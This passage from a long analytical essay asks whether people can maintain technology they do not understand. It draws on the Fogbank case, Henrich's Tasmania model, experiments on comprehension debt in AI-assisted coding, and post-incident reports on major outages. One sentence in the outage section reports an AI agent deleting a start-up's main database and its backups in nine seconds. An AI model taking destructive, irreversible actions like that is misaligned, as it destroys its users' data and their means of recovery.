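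The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. The researchers paid students partly for their own results and partly for those of the next person. After the five tries, each student answered ten what-if questions by predicting which of two wheels would reach the bottom first.

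The wheels' average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, which shortened a run from about 29 seconds to about 25. The fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23 seconds. But the average score on the test hardly changed, going from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47.

In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. Their wheels improved at about the same rate, and their understanding barely rose. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 32 received one covering only one of the two factors, six received one covering both, and 18 received one covering neither. Those with a one-factor theory did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, apparently because they mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory. These groups were small, but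 the result suggests that a partial explanation can keep people from noticing what it leaves out.

The experiment is good evidence that people can improve a technology by keeping whatever works. But the students learned the result of each try within about half a minute, a bad wheel hurt nobody, and the track stayed the same. On a much longer track, a fast start would presumably matter less and a different wheel might win. The fifth students in the chains, who understood the wheel no better than the first, would then have had to go back to trial and error, and the operators of a nuclear plant can't learn that way.

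### Replies from technical reasoning and prior knowledge

Some researchers think the experiment underrates what the students knew. Olivier Morin, then a research group leader at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, told *Scientific American* ("Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It") that imperfect understanding is still understanding. He pointed out that the students avoided settings that made the wheel worse in both respects. The designs they tried support this, since the centre of mass was usually either in the middle of the wheel or up and to the right, where it helps the wheel start. So the students were choosing among plausible designs, even if they couldn't explain why one was better.

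Other researchers attribute such choices to technical reasoning, the ability to think about cause and effect in physical objects. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, tested whether people instead draw on what they already know about familiar things. They asked 1,243 participants to invent new items by combining old ones. Some participants saw pictures of real things, such as a stone and a branch, while others saw abstract symbols standing for the same items. Those who saw symbols did no better than chance, even when they worked in groups and could learn from one another's discoveries.

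This is strong evidence that blind trial and error is not enough when there are very many possible combinations. But the knowledge that helped was fairly shallow, like knowing that sharp stones cut without knowing why. Yaman and colleagues distinguish this from insight into how a thing works. The finding therefore fits Derex's result that people can improve a device they don't properly understand.

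It also suggests a limit on what people can repair by tinkering. A farmer with a broken plough can draw on a lifetime of experience with wood, iron and soil, but an engineer facing a fault in an unfamiliar control system may be more like the participants who saw only symbols.

### Fogbank, a material that was hard to make again

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s, and then dismantled all the facilities except a small pilot plant. The National Nuclear Security Administration later needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's audit office, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

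In 2000 the NNSA began a programme to extend the life of the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. It listed Fogbank as one of the programme's biggest risks and considered an easier substitute, but dropped the idea because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready during the wait.

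In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe for Fogbank, but said that the departure of experienced staff had made it harder to build a new production line. It also said that the new material was at least as good as the old.

A detail from a 2009 article in a Los Alamos laboratory journal may explain how both accounts could be largely right. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that the staff reconstructed the process from historical records, but their Fogbank came out purer than the original. The warheads needed one of the old impurities, so the staff had to change the process to restore it. The original makers may never have known that the impurity mattered. If so, even perfect records of what they knew would have omitted that fact.

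Lost understanding was not the only cause of the delay. The new factory opened about a year late because of an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and GAO notes that the programme was delayed by almost exactly as long. The Navy could also wait, because it still had the old warheads and knew how to use them. Fogbank shows that a rich country can lose the ability to rebuild something it still uses every day and then regain it, at least when it has money and working laboratories and can wait several years.

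### How a population might lose a skill

The anthropologist Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, offers a mathematical model of how a population could lose a skill gradually, with no one deciding to give it up. Imagine *N* people who make fishing nets, each with a level of skill *z*. In every generation, all the learners try to copy the best net-maker. A typical learner ends up worse than the best net-maker by an amount α. But luck, mistakes and experiments make the results vary, and β measures how widely. A few learners may even surpass the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by

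Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N).

Here ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*, and ε is a mathematical constant of about 0.577. The term β(ε + ln *N*) is the average lead of the best of *N* people over a typical person. The population's skill improves if this lead is larger than α, the loss in copying, and declines if it is smaller.

Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners needed to keep the skill going, which is e^(α/β − ε). That is about 616 people if α/β is 7 and about 4,550 if it is 9. A skill that is somewhat harder to copy needs many more learners because the best person in a group improves only slowly as the group grows. Doubling the number of learners adds just 0.69β to the lead.

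Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Allowing for children, older people and the division of work between men and women, he estimated that a typical skill had about 800 learners. With that many learners, a skill with α/β of 7 would improve by about 0.26β per generation, while one with α/β of 9 would decline by 1.74β.

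The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these became rarer after the island was cut off and disappeared between 3,000 and 4,000 years ago. Over the same period, their stone tools improved slightly. By the time Europeans came, the islanders had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more.

### The dispute over Tasmania

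Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians gave up these tools for good reasons. One suggested that grease and ochre protected them from the cold better than clothing did. Henrich replies that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder climate and still had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes. His model predicts that they would keep such tools, because they were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. But two places can differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

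Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the explanation. The model behind it assumes that everyone copies the most skilled person. In simulations where children learn only from a parent of the same sex, or copy whatever most people do, a larger population no longer means greater skill. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that parents do most of the teaching.

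Henrich had partly anticipated this objection. If people copy the most skilled person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, his formula for the change in skill is multiplied by *p*, so skills grow or decline more slowly but the number of learners needed stays the same. This holds only if people copy the most skilled person at least some of the time. The formula also implies that a skill loses nothing on average when it passes from parent to child, which seems optimistic if it loses so much when people copy an expert.

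Vaesen and colleagues add that people can respond to a declining skill in many ways. If their nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100, they can practise more, trade with neighbours, eat something else or accept the smaller catch. The critics also argue that the model's predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. The meaning of "complex" is also in dispute. Henrich uses the word for skills that are hard to copy, but on Herbert Simon's definition, which concerns how a thing's parts depend on one another, population size matters only under some conditions.

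Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that small populations lose complex technology. Still, the model reveals a real weakness in modern societies. The relevant population is the people learning a particular skill, who could number a few dozen in a world of eight billion. Manuals, schools and precise instruments make copying more accurate, so a modern skill can probably survive with far fewer learners than one that people pick up by watching, though Fogbank suggests that it still needs some.

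Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, the loss of these tools was not a collapse. People lived on the island for thousands of years without bone tools and hunted with one-piece spears and throwing clubs.

### When ignorance becomes dangerous

Not understanding a technology becomes dangerous when a change makes the technology stop working, nobody can repair it in time, and nothing else can do its job.

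A routine works whether or not anyone knows why, as long as nothing important changes. But people who don't know why it works can't tell which changes are important. The makers of the new Fogbank, for example, had no reason to suspect that a purer material would be worse.

How quickly people must repair a technology depends on how long they can manage without it. If a hospital's batteries last eight hours, someone has to restore the power within that time, and an expert who needs a week to find the fault is no help. A town with enough water in its reservoir for 30 days has time to find an expert, or even to train one.

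A substitute can be worse than the original and still prevent a disaster, as long as the same problem doesn't disable it too. For example, tanker trucks could bring water to a town whose pumps had stopped, but not if the trucks and the repair crew both relied on a fuel depot that had run out.

A what-if test for people who maintain a critical system should include questions about repairing it when other systems are down. An engineer who can mend a pump only by downloading the manual and ordering a part may answer every question correctly on an ordinary day but very few during a long blackout.

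## Measuring whether AI is widening the gap in understanding

Most of the evidence on whether AI reduces people's understanding of their technology comes from software. Programmers took up AI early, and researchers can quickly test whether someone understands a short program. A widening gap in software would matter outside the industry because power grids, hospitals and payment systems depend on it.

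### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between how much software people have put into use and how much of it they understand. The term is modeled on "technical debt", which programmers use for the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. A team that uses code it doesn't understand saves time now but may lose that time later, when the code breaks or needs changing.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that, by the eighth week of a course, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. The students first blamed messy code, but it turned out that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey treats this lack of understanding as a debt belonging to the whole team, since its members can divide the understanding between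 them.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by working programmers. It measures cognitive debt as the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand for its present or future work, so a program the team will never touch again adds no debt. The paper also notes that the problem is older than AI, because programmers have always copied code and used other people's components without fully understanding them. Some debt is therefore normal, and the important question is whether it is growing.

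*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that the amount of AI a team uses is a poor guide to its debt. Someone can leave most of the writing to AI and still be able to test and explain the result, while a single critical component that nobody can explain may create a large debt.

### Searching for planted faults

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people understand code they have just produced. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. The three short tasks were removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant wrote one program alone, produced another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third.

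The experimenters then planted faults, such as a plus changed to a minus. They put four in each program a participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had not known this test was coming, so they had no special reason to study their code.

| | Self-written code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
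| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of found faults they spotted from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | Not applicable |

On average, participants were 20 per cent faster on self-written code than on generated code and found 11 per cent more faults in relative terms, a difference of 8.5 percentage points, or about one extra fault for every three programs. After adjusting for experience and skill, Oertel and colleagues estimated that participants needed about 22 per cent less time per fault in self-written code. The margin of error runs from 1 to 38 per cent, so the gap is probably real but could be very small.

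Participants also produced a program faster with AI, in about 14 and a half minutes rather than almost 25. They later lost 30 seconds when searching the program, so they would have had to search it about 20 times to lose the ten minutes they had gained. But this calculation leaves out the faults they missed, and one missed fault in a working system can easily waste more than ten minutes.

Participants who copied the task description into the AI chat and kept most of the code it generated took longer to find each fault. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one called this "a problem for my future self".

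These numbers may not apply to large systems. Each program was a single small block of code, and the test came in the same session, whereas engineers often repair code they last saw months ago. The AI was a small model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off. It only answered questions in a chat, while many programmers now use agents that edit the code themselves. A stronger model needs less correcting, so its users might learn less from it, but its code might also be easier to follow. The test also partly measured memory, since someone who remembers typing a plus sign will notice if it has been changed to a minus without working out what the change does.

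### What people lose and what they keep

Participants in that experiment already knew the programming language, whereas *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied programmers who had to learn something new. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two tasks with an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The group with AI did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

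The largest difference was on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had made more mistakes and had to fix them, which probably taught them what to look for. In the AI group, four people who only pasted in the AI's code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Two others who had the AI write the code but then asked it how the code worked averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people who ask such questions may learn more anyway.

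Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a website for a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Afterwards the students saw pairs of equivalent pieces of code and had to say which was in their own program. Chatbot users were right 96 per cent of the time and agent users 59 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. Agent users were also worse at saying what a piece of their code was for, scoring 63 per cent compared with 86 per cent for chatbot users.

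Agent users scored 74 per cent on what-if questions and chatbot users scored 75. One question was what would happen to the line showing whose turn it was if its label changed in one file but nowhere else. Questions like this come closest to testing the understanding that people need for repairs, so the result counts against the view that AI has already damaged it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how their website behaved without understanding its code. Each student answered at most three what-if questions.

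The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did about as well as the others, apparently because they started from better code, which made up for understanding it less. They did an estimated 4 percentage points better, but the margin of error runs from 16 points behind to 24 ahead, so the effect could be large in either direction. Oertel and colleagues also mention a 21-person experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI.

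It is clear that people who let AI write their code remember less of it and get less practice at finding errors. There is much weaker evidence that they become worse at predicting what the code will do.

### Accepting code first and understanding it later

Professional programmers often use code they know they don't understand, as long as it works. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build AI programming agents, then surveyed 80 more. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, so people had started to give up reading them. Another had written no code by hand for six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines.

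When such code breaks, some teams ask the AI to fix it and then rerun their tests. Of the people surveyed, 53.9 per cent rated this as effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the survey. Lyu and colleagues say that it leaves the debt in place, because the program works again but the team still can't explain it and depends on AI more than before.

One interviewee proposed a more radical approach, which Lyu and colleagues call "regenerative software". The team would keep its specifications and tests, and have AI rewrite the program whenever the team needed a new one. The team would then be able to replace a system, provided that the specifications were complete, but they often aren't. Another interviewee explained that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth, so a programmer has to ask a colleague why the code is the way it is, which the AI can't do.

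These interviewees build AI agents for a living, so they are not typical. But *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) found similar habits among 116 developers in Bangladesh. Of these, 93.1 per cent agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. This shows that the experience is common among programmers, but not how much of their code it affects.

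Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build an application, then asked each to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while several others could not find it. Two developers who had typed almost none of their code were as fast as anyone. Their teams had given the AI standing instructions to arrange every program in the same way, so they knew where everything would be. If that result holds up, a company could reduce its comprehension debt with fairly little effort by having AI write code in a familiar layout.

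### How much code there is

Even a small loss of understanding adds up if the amount of code grows fast enough. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reports a securities filing in which Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who could read a colleague's daily output in half an hour in 2024 would now need over 22 hours.

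Suppose a team understands 90 per cent of the 100,000 lines of code it wrote by hand, which leaves 10,000 lines it doesn't understand. With AI, its codebase grows to a million lines, of which it understands 80 per cent. It now doesn't understand 200,000 lines, 20 times as many as before, although the share it understands has fallen by only ten percentage points. This example is optimistic, because it assumes that the same people can understand almost nine times as much code as before.

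Lines of code are a crude measure. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees complained that agents leave duplicated and obsolete code behind, so some of the growth is redundant. And 100 lines that control a pump matter more than 10,000 in a discarded experiment. Anthropic is also an extreme case because it makes the AI it programs with. Comprehension debt is very probably growing at companies that work like this, but none of these studies measured it at an electricity or water company.

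### Checking without understanding

People can be sure that something is right without understanding why. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

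At ten seconds a line, reading the whole proof would take one person more than 23 years of full-time work. People could know that the theorem is true without reading the proof, as long as they made sure that the final statement really was the Riemann hypothesis and that the program used to check the proof was sound. But this doesn't give mathematicians what they usually want from a proof, such as an idea of which other problems the method might solve and where it would fail.

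A version of 76,000 lines, more than 220 times shorter, followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). At the same pace, someone could read this version in about five weeks. At least in mathematics, something far too long to read can apparently become readable within days, though someone who followed every line might still not see why the proof works.

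Engineers can use the same kind of checking for technology, for instance to prove that a control program never opens two particular valves at once. Such a proof covers only what the engineers thought to specify. A proof about a power grid can also stop applying, because the grid, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, changes as it acquires new kinds of customers and equipment. When a change breaks one of the proof's assumptions, somebody has to work out what depended on that assumption.

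Computer scientists have started to ask for evidence of understanding as well as correct results. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, changed its rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, according to its programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Authors may use AI, but each paper needs a video in which one of them explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and every submission is public and names its authors. A video is a fairly weak test, because an author can rehearse it. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees examine how well candidates understand a few of their own papers. This may be a better test, because an interviewer can ask what would happen if an assumption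 changed.

### AI as an aid to understanding

AI can also recover knowledge that people have lost. A finished program consists of machine instructions that are very hard to read or change, and the source code that programmers wrote may have disappeared. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (October 2026), 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, work that used to take teams of volunteers years. The same technique could let owners of old industrial software change programs whose programmers have retired.

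TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that decompilation suits AI because a computer can automatically compare the rebuilt program with the original. Someone repairing a broken system may have no working original to compare it with. The hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of decompilation. Volunteers who spent years on a game presumably learned how it worked, so fewer people may be able to explain the source code even as more of it becomes available.

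AI can be used to explain a system as well as to rebuild it. Some of the programmers whose articles Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed ask it to explain unfamiliar code, or to quiz them on a change and block the change until they can explain it themselves. It is uncertain whether this works. The two people who questioned the AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did very well. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64 per cent on the comprehension questions, while those who pasted in the instructions averaged 65 per cent. Perhaps the six asked because they were already struggling to understand it. Storey is wary of having AI write a team's explanations, because the team may then appear to understand the system when it doesn't.

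The code itself could become easier to understand. Among the students who used an agent in Balepur and colleagues' study, those with shorter programs understood their code better. Companies that sell programming agents could train them to write short, plain code, but may have little reason to do so while customers choose agents mainly for speed. The students preferred using the agent, although they recognised that they understood less with it.

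### When only the AI understands

Suppose no engineer can still predict what a town's pump software would do in a drought, but an AI can predict this and repair the software. By the what-if measure, the AI understands the software, and that understanding is useful to the town. An AI that can repair thousands of systems at once may protect people better than a few engineers who are hard to replace.

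The town then has to judge whether the AI is right. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might one day let people check its reasoning directly, but on 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team moved its focus from explaining models completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into text are making progress. Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence. For now, people mostly have to judge an AI by its results. Opacity could hide misaligned goals, but it is also a problem with an obedient AI, which can make an honest mistake about a pump.

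AI suppliers also change their models. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees complained that a supplier's update could make their systems better or worse even when they had changed nothing themselves. So even if a town tests its AI thoroughly, it might be relying on a different model a month later.

The most serious problem is that the AI may fail together with the system it is supposed to repair. In a hypothetical case, engineers used to fix each failure in 24 hours. With AI they take one hour, but they have lost so much practice that they would now need 72 hours without it. If the AI is available for 99 failures out of 100, total repair time falls from 2,400 hours to 171, but the one failure without AI lasts three times as long as it used to. The average repair time hides this rare long failure, which is the kind that bears on whether civilisation could collapse.

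That failure is also unlikely to be random. Most AI runs in distant data centres that need electricity, cooling and a network connection, and a long blackout could cut off all three. An AI service that works 99.9 per cent of the time in normal years may still be down during a long blackout, when the grid's engineers need it most.

Utilities could keep a model on their own computers, with a generator to power them. This is practical, since Oertel and colleagues ran theirs locally for data protection. But when they gave their small model only the description of the grading task, its first attempt at the program was wrong all ten times. Larger models that anyone can download do better, but need more hardware and power. Utilities would also need to store the system's documents with the model and have people who could carry out the repairs it recommended.

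### Measurements that would settle the trend

All these experiments compare people with and without AI at one moment, so none can show a trend. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the underlying difficulty is that controlled experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only on a small scale, while data on AI use cover far more people but don't show what they learn.

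Companies already keep some relevant records. Programmers cited by Tavantzis and colleagues suggest tracking how long a team takes to restore service after a failure and what share of its changes cause failures. AI could improve both figures even as people's own abilities got worse. Another suggestion is a quarterly audit in which two engineers try to explain the files that change most often. This would measure human understanding more directly, though an engineer who explains a file well can still be slow to find a fault in it.

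The best measurement would be a yearly trial of how well engineers can repair systems without AI. Researchers would plant faults in copies of the systems that run a water supply, a hospital or a payment network, and ask the engineers who maintain those systems to restore service. The researchers would choose at random which teams could use AI. Some of the teams without it would also have to work without the internet and outside suppliers, as they might in a real blackout. The faults would have to be equally hard each year, and the copies up to date, so that the results reflected the growth of the real systems.

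| Repairs with AI | Repairs without AI | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Getting faster | No slower than before | AI is adding to what people can do |
| Getting faster | Getting slower | The ability to repair is moving from people to AI |
| Getting slower | Getting slower | Systems are outgrowing both |

To detect reliably that the share of failed repairs had doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 200 unaided trials in each of the two years they compared. They would need nearly 700 in each year to detect a rise from 10 to 15 per cent.

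They should also compare each repair time with how long people can manage without the service, since a repair that takes ten hours instead of two matters far more to a hospital running on batteries than to a town with a full reservoir.

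## Reading the record of large technical failures

Models can help us work out how a complex system might fail, but to learn how far real failures spread and how people reverse them, we have to study cases that have been investigated. Six such cases are the "Flash Crash" of US share prices in 2010, a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024, the Iberian blackout and an Amazon cloud outage in 2025, and Microsoft's outage in November 2026 and the grounding of US air traffic the next day.

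### How the failures began

On 6 May 2010 a large trader set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. But high-frequency firms were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The program used volume as a measure of how many buyers there were, and the regulators' report, excerpted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), warns that this is not reliable.

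At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a routine update, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update required 21 pieces of data, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20, so the program read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool was built on the assumption that all 21 would be supplied, and no test covered the case where only 20 were.

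The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began with too much voltage. Many generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing work. When the voltage rises too far, they disconnect to avoid damage and stop absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, three groups of generators in Spain with a combined output of about 2,010 megawatts, or 8 per cent of Spanish demand, disconnected between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17. Four seconds later, Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco.

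The operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it by hand, and only about 58 per cent of its capacity was connected. The automatic defences worked as planned but did not help, because they cut off customers when power is short, and reducing the load on a line raises its voltage.

Amazon's outage began in the address list for DynamoDB, a database that many of its other cloud services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that three copies of one program updated the list, so that the list would survive the loss of a copy. On 19 October 2025 one copy ran unusually late. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it installed that plan, a second copy installed a much newer one and began deleting old plans. The late copy then replaced the new plan with its old one, and the second copy deleted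 the old plan, which left the address blank. None of the copies could repair it.

The grounding of US flights began with a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. Newsday's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that technicians working on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network failed to install the router on 21 October 2026. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through despite a continuing problem with a flawed fibre-optic line. The router then flooded the network with messages through a backup copper line. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress he was surprised that a device in such a remote place could do this.

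Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) on its outage attributes the missing server capacity to planned maintenance, whereas the preliminary report had attributed it to an unrelated issue. The company had also built two different gateway systems so that one could take over from the other, and this takeover sent Teams traffic to the defective servers. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that engineers needed about three hours to work out that traffic had not grown. The servers were overloaded because so many others had become unavailable.

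In every case except the Flash Crash, a protective measure contributed to the failure: security software, self-protecting generators, extra copies of a program, a backup line, or a backup gateway. This fits Perrow's warning that safety devices add interactions of their own. It is also partly to be expected in well-protected systems. Protection stops most simple faults, and those rarely get long reports, so the failures that become famous are the ones that protection missed or contributed to.

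### The part that AI played

Investigators have not traced any of the six to AI-written code or an AI agent, and the connection reported so far is less direct. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks and the National Security Agency tied some of the other US outages of November 2026 to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, describes the same problem. If AI finds flaws faster than people can test the repairs, it can increase the number of outages even when it wrote none of the code that failed.

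A report described in *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) suggests that four in five organisations have had an outage because of AI-written code. But in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, a programmer's warning about this danger, Woodruff (2026) concedes that nobody can point to AI-written code as the cause of any of the November outages, and that Amazon denied such code had caused any of its outages in March. The two accounts can both be right if most of these failures are small. Woodruff also mentions an agent that deleted a start-up's main database and its backups in nine seconds. That case was tiny, but it is relevant to repair because the agent destroyed the means of recovery along with the original.

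### Where the failures stopped

| Failure | Path of spread | Reach | Time to recovery | What restored service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Trading programs reacting to one another | US share and futures markets | About 20 minutes | A five-second trading pause; exchanges later cancelled the worst trades |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One faulty file sent to many machines | Over 8 million Windows computers | 10 days to reach about 99% | Withdrawal of the file, then repairs to individual machines |
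| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Generators disconnecting in turn | All of mainland Spain and Portugal | 12 hours (Portugal), 16 hours (Spain) | Hydroelectric plants and links to France and Morocco |
| Amazon, 2025 | Services that needed the database | Mainly one data-centre region | 14.5 hours | Manual correction, limits on new requests, restarts |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Servers passing on their traffic | Email and Teams worldwide | Almost 24 hours | A newly written update |
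| US air traffic, 2026 | A flood of messages | Departures across the US | Over 4 hours | Holding aircraft on the ground while technicians worked |

Three of these failures spread easily from one sector to another. The CrowdStrike update and the Microsoft outage hit organisations that had little in common except a supplier, and the blackout hit everything in two countries that ran on mains electricity. Amazon's outage also disrupted services run by other organisations, such as the messaging service Signal, which was down for hours according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. None of the six failures cut off a basic service such as electricity or water worldwide.

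Most of these failures stopped where systems differed or were separated. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file. Amazon customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies. The blackout stayed on the Iberian side of the French border after the lines there disconnected, apart from a brief disturbance in south-west France, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe. Such boundaries do not always hold. Microsoft had left gaps between blocks of servers in different regions, but a separate fault let the failure cross them.

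Unlike most systems, air traffic control has a safe way to stop. Controllers kept aircraft at their gates, which limited the harm from a dangerous fault to expensive disruption. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports the FAA's own figure of about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, not all because of the ground stop, while press totals run from 16,000 to over 20,000. A power grid has no comparable way to stop safely, because cutting the power causes the harm.

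### Repairing the fault was the quick part

CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but those that had crashed could not stay on long enough to download a correction, and in many cases someone had to repair them in person. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the number of machines running had returned to about 99 per cent of its usual level by 29 July, ten days later.

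Amazon's engineers repaired the original fault by restoring the address list in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes. The program that manages Amazon's servers had lost its registrations with them during the outage, and after the repair it tried to renew them all at once. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 100,000 registrations need renewing, the program handles 5,000 a minute, and a request expires after ten minutes. Half of the requests expire before their turn and rejoin the queue. AWS writes that the situation "had no established operational recovery procedure". The engineers tried several things before they slowed the incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Later, a safety check began removing healthy equipment from service, and the engineers had to switch off its automatic response.

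Microsoft had the same trouble when its servers came back and were immediately overloaded by waiting traffic. In Spain and Portugal the difficulty was physical, because most power stations need electricity to start. A dead grid therefore depends on the few that can make a "black start" without it. Power Peak Digest describes failed first attempts and lines that repeatedly tripped, though Spain had eight small working islands of grid by 15:30. Restarting a large system seems to be a separate problem from repairing it, and one that engineers get fewer chances to practise.

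All six recoveries relied on things that had not failed. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from the EU agency for energy regulators, credits the recovery to hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco, and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, calls the interconnection crucial. The people who repaired the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed had electricity and could travel. Amazon's recovery comes closest to an exception. Its engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could continue, and customers could not report problems through the support system for almost three hours.

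So the other five cases, like Microsoft's repair, show that people can restart a broken system from outside it, but not that they could restart one if nothing were outside it.

### Complexity and safety rising together

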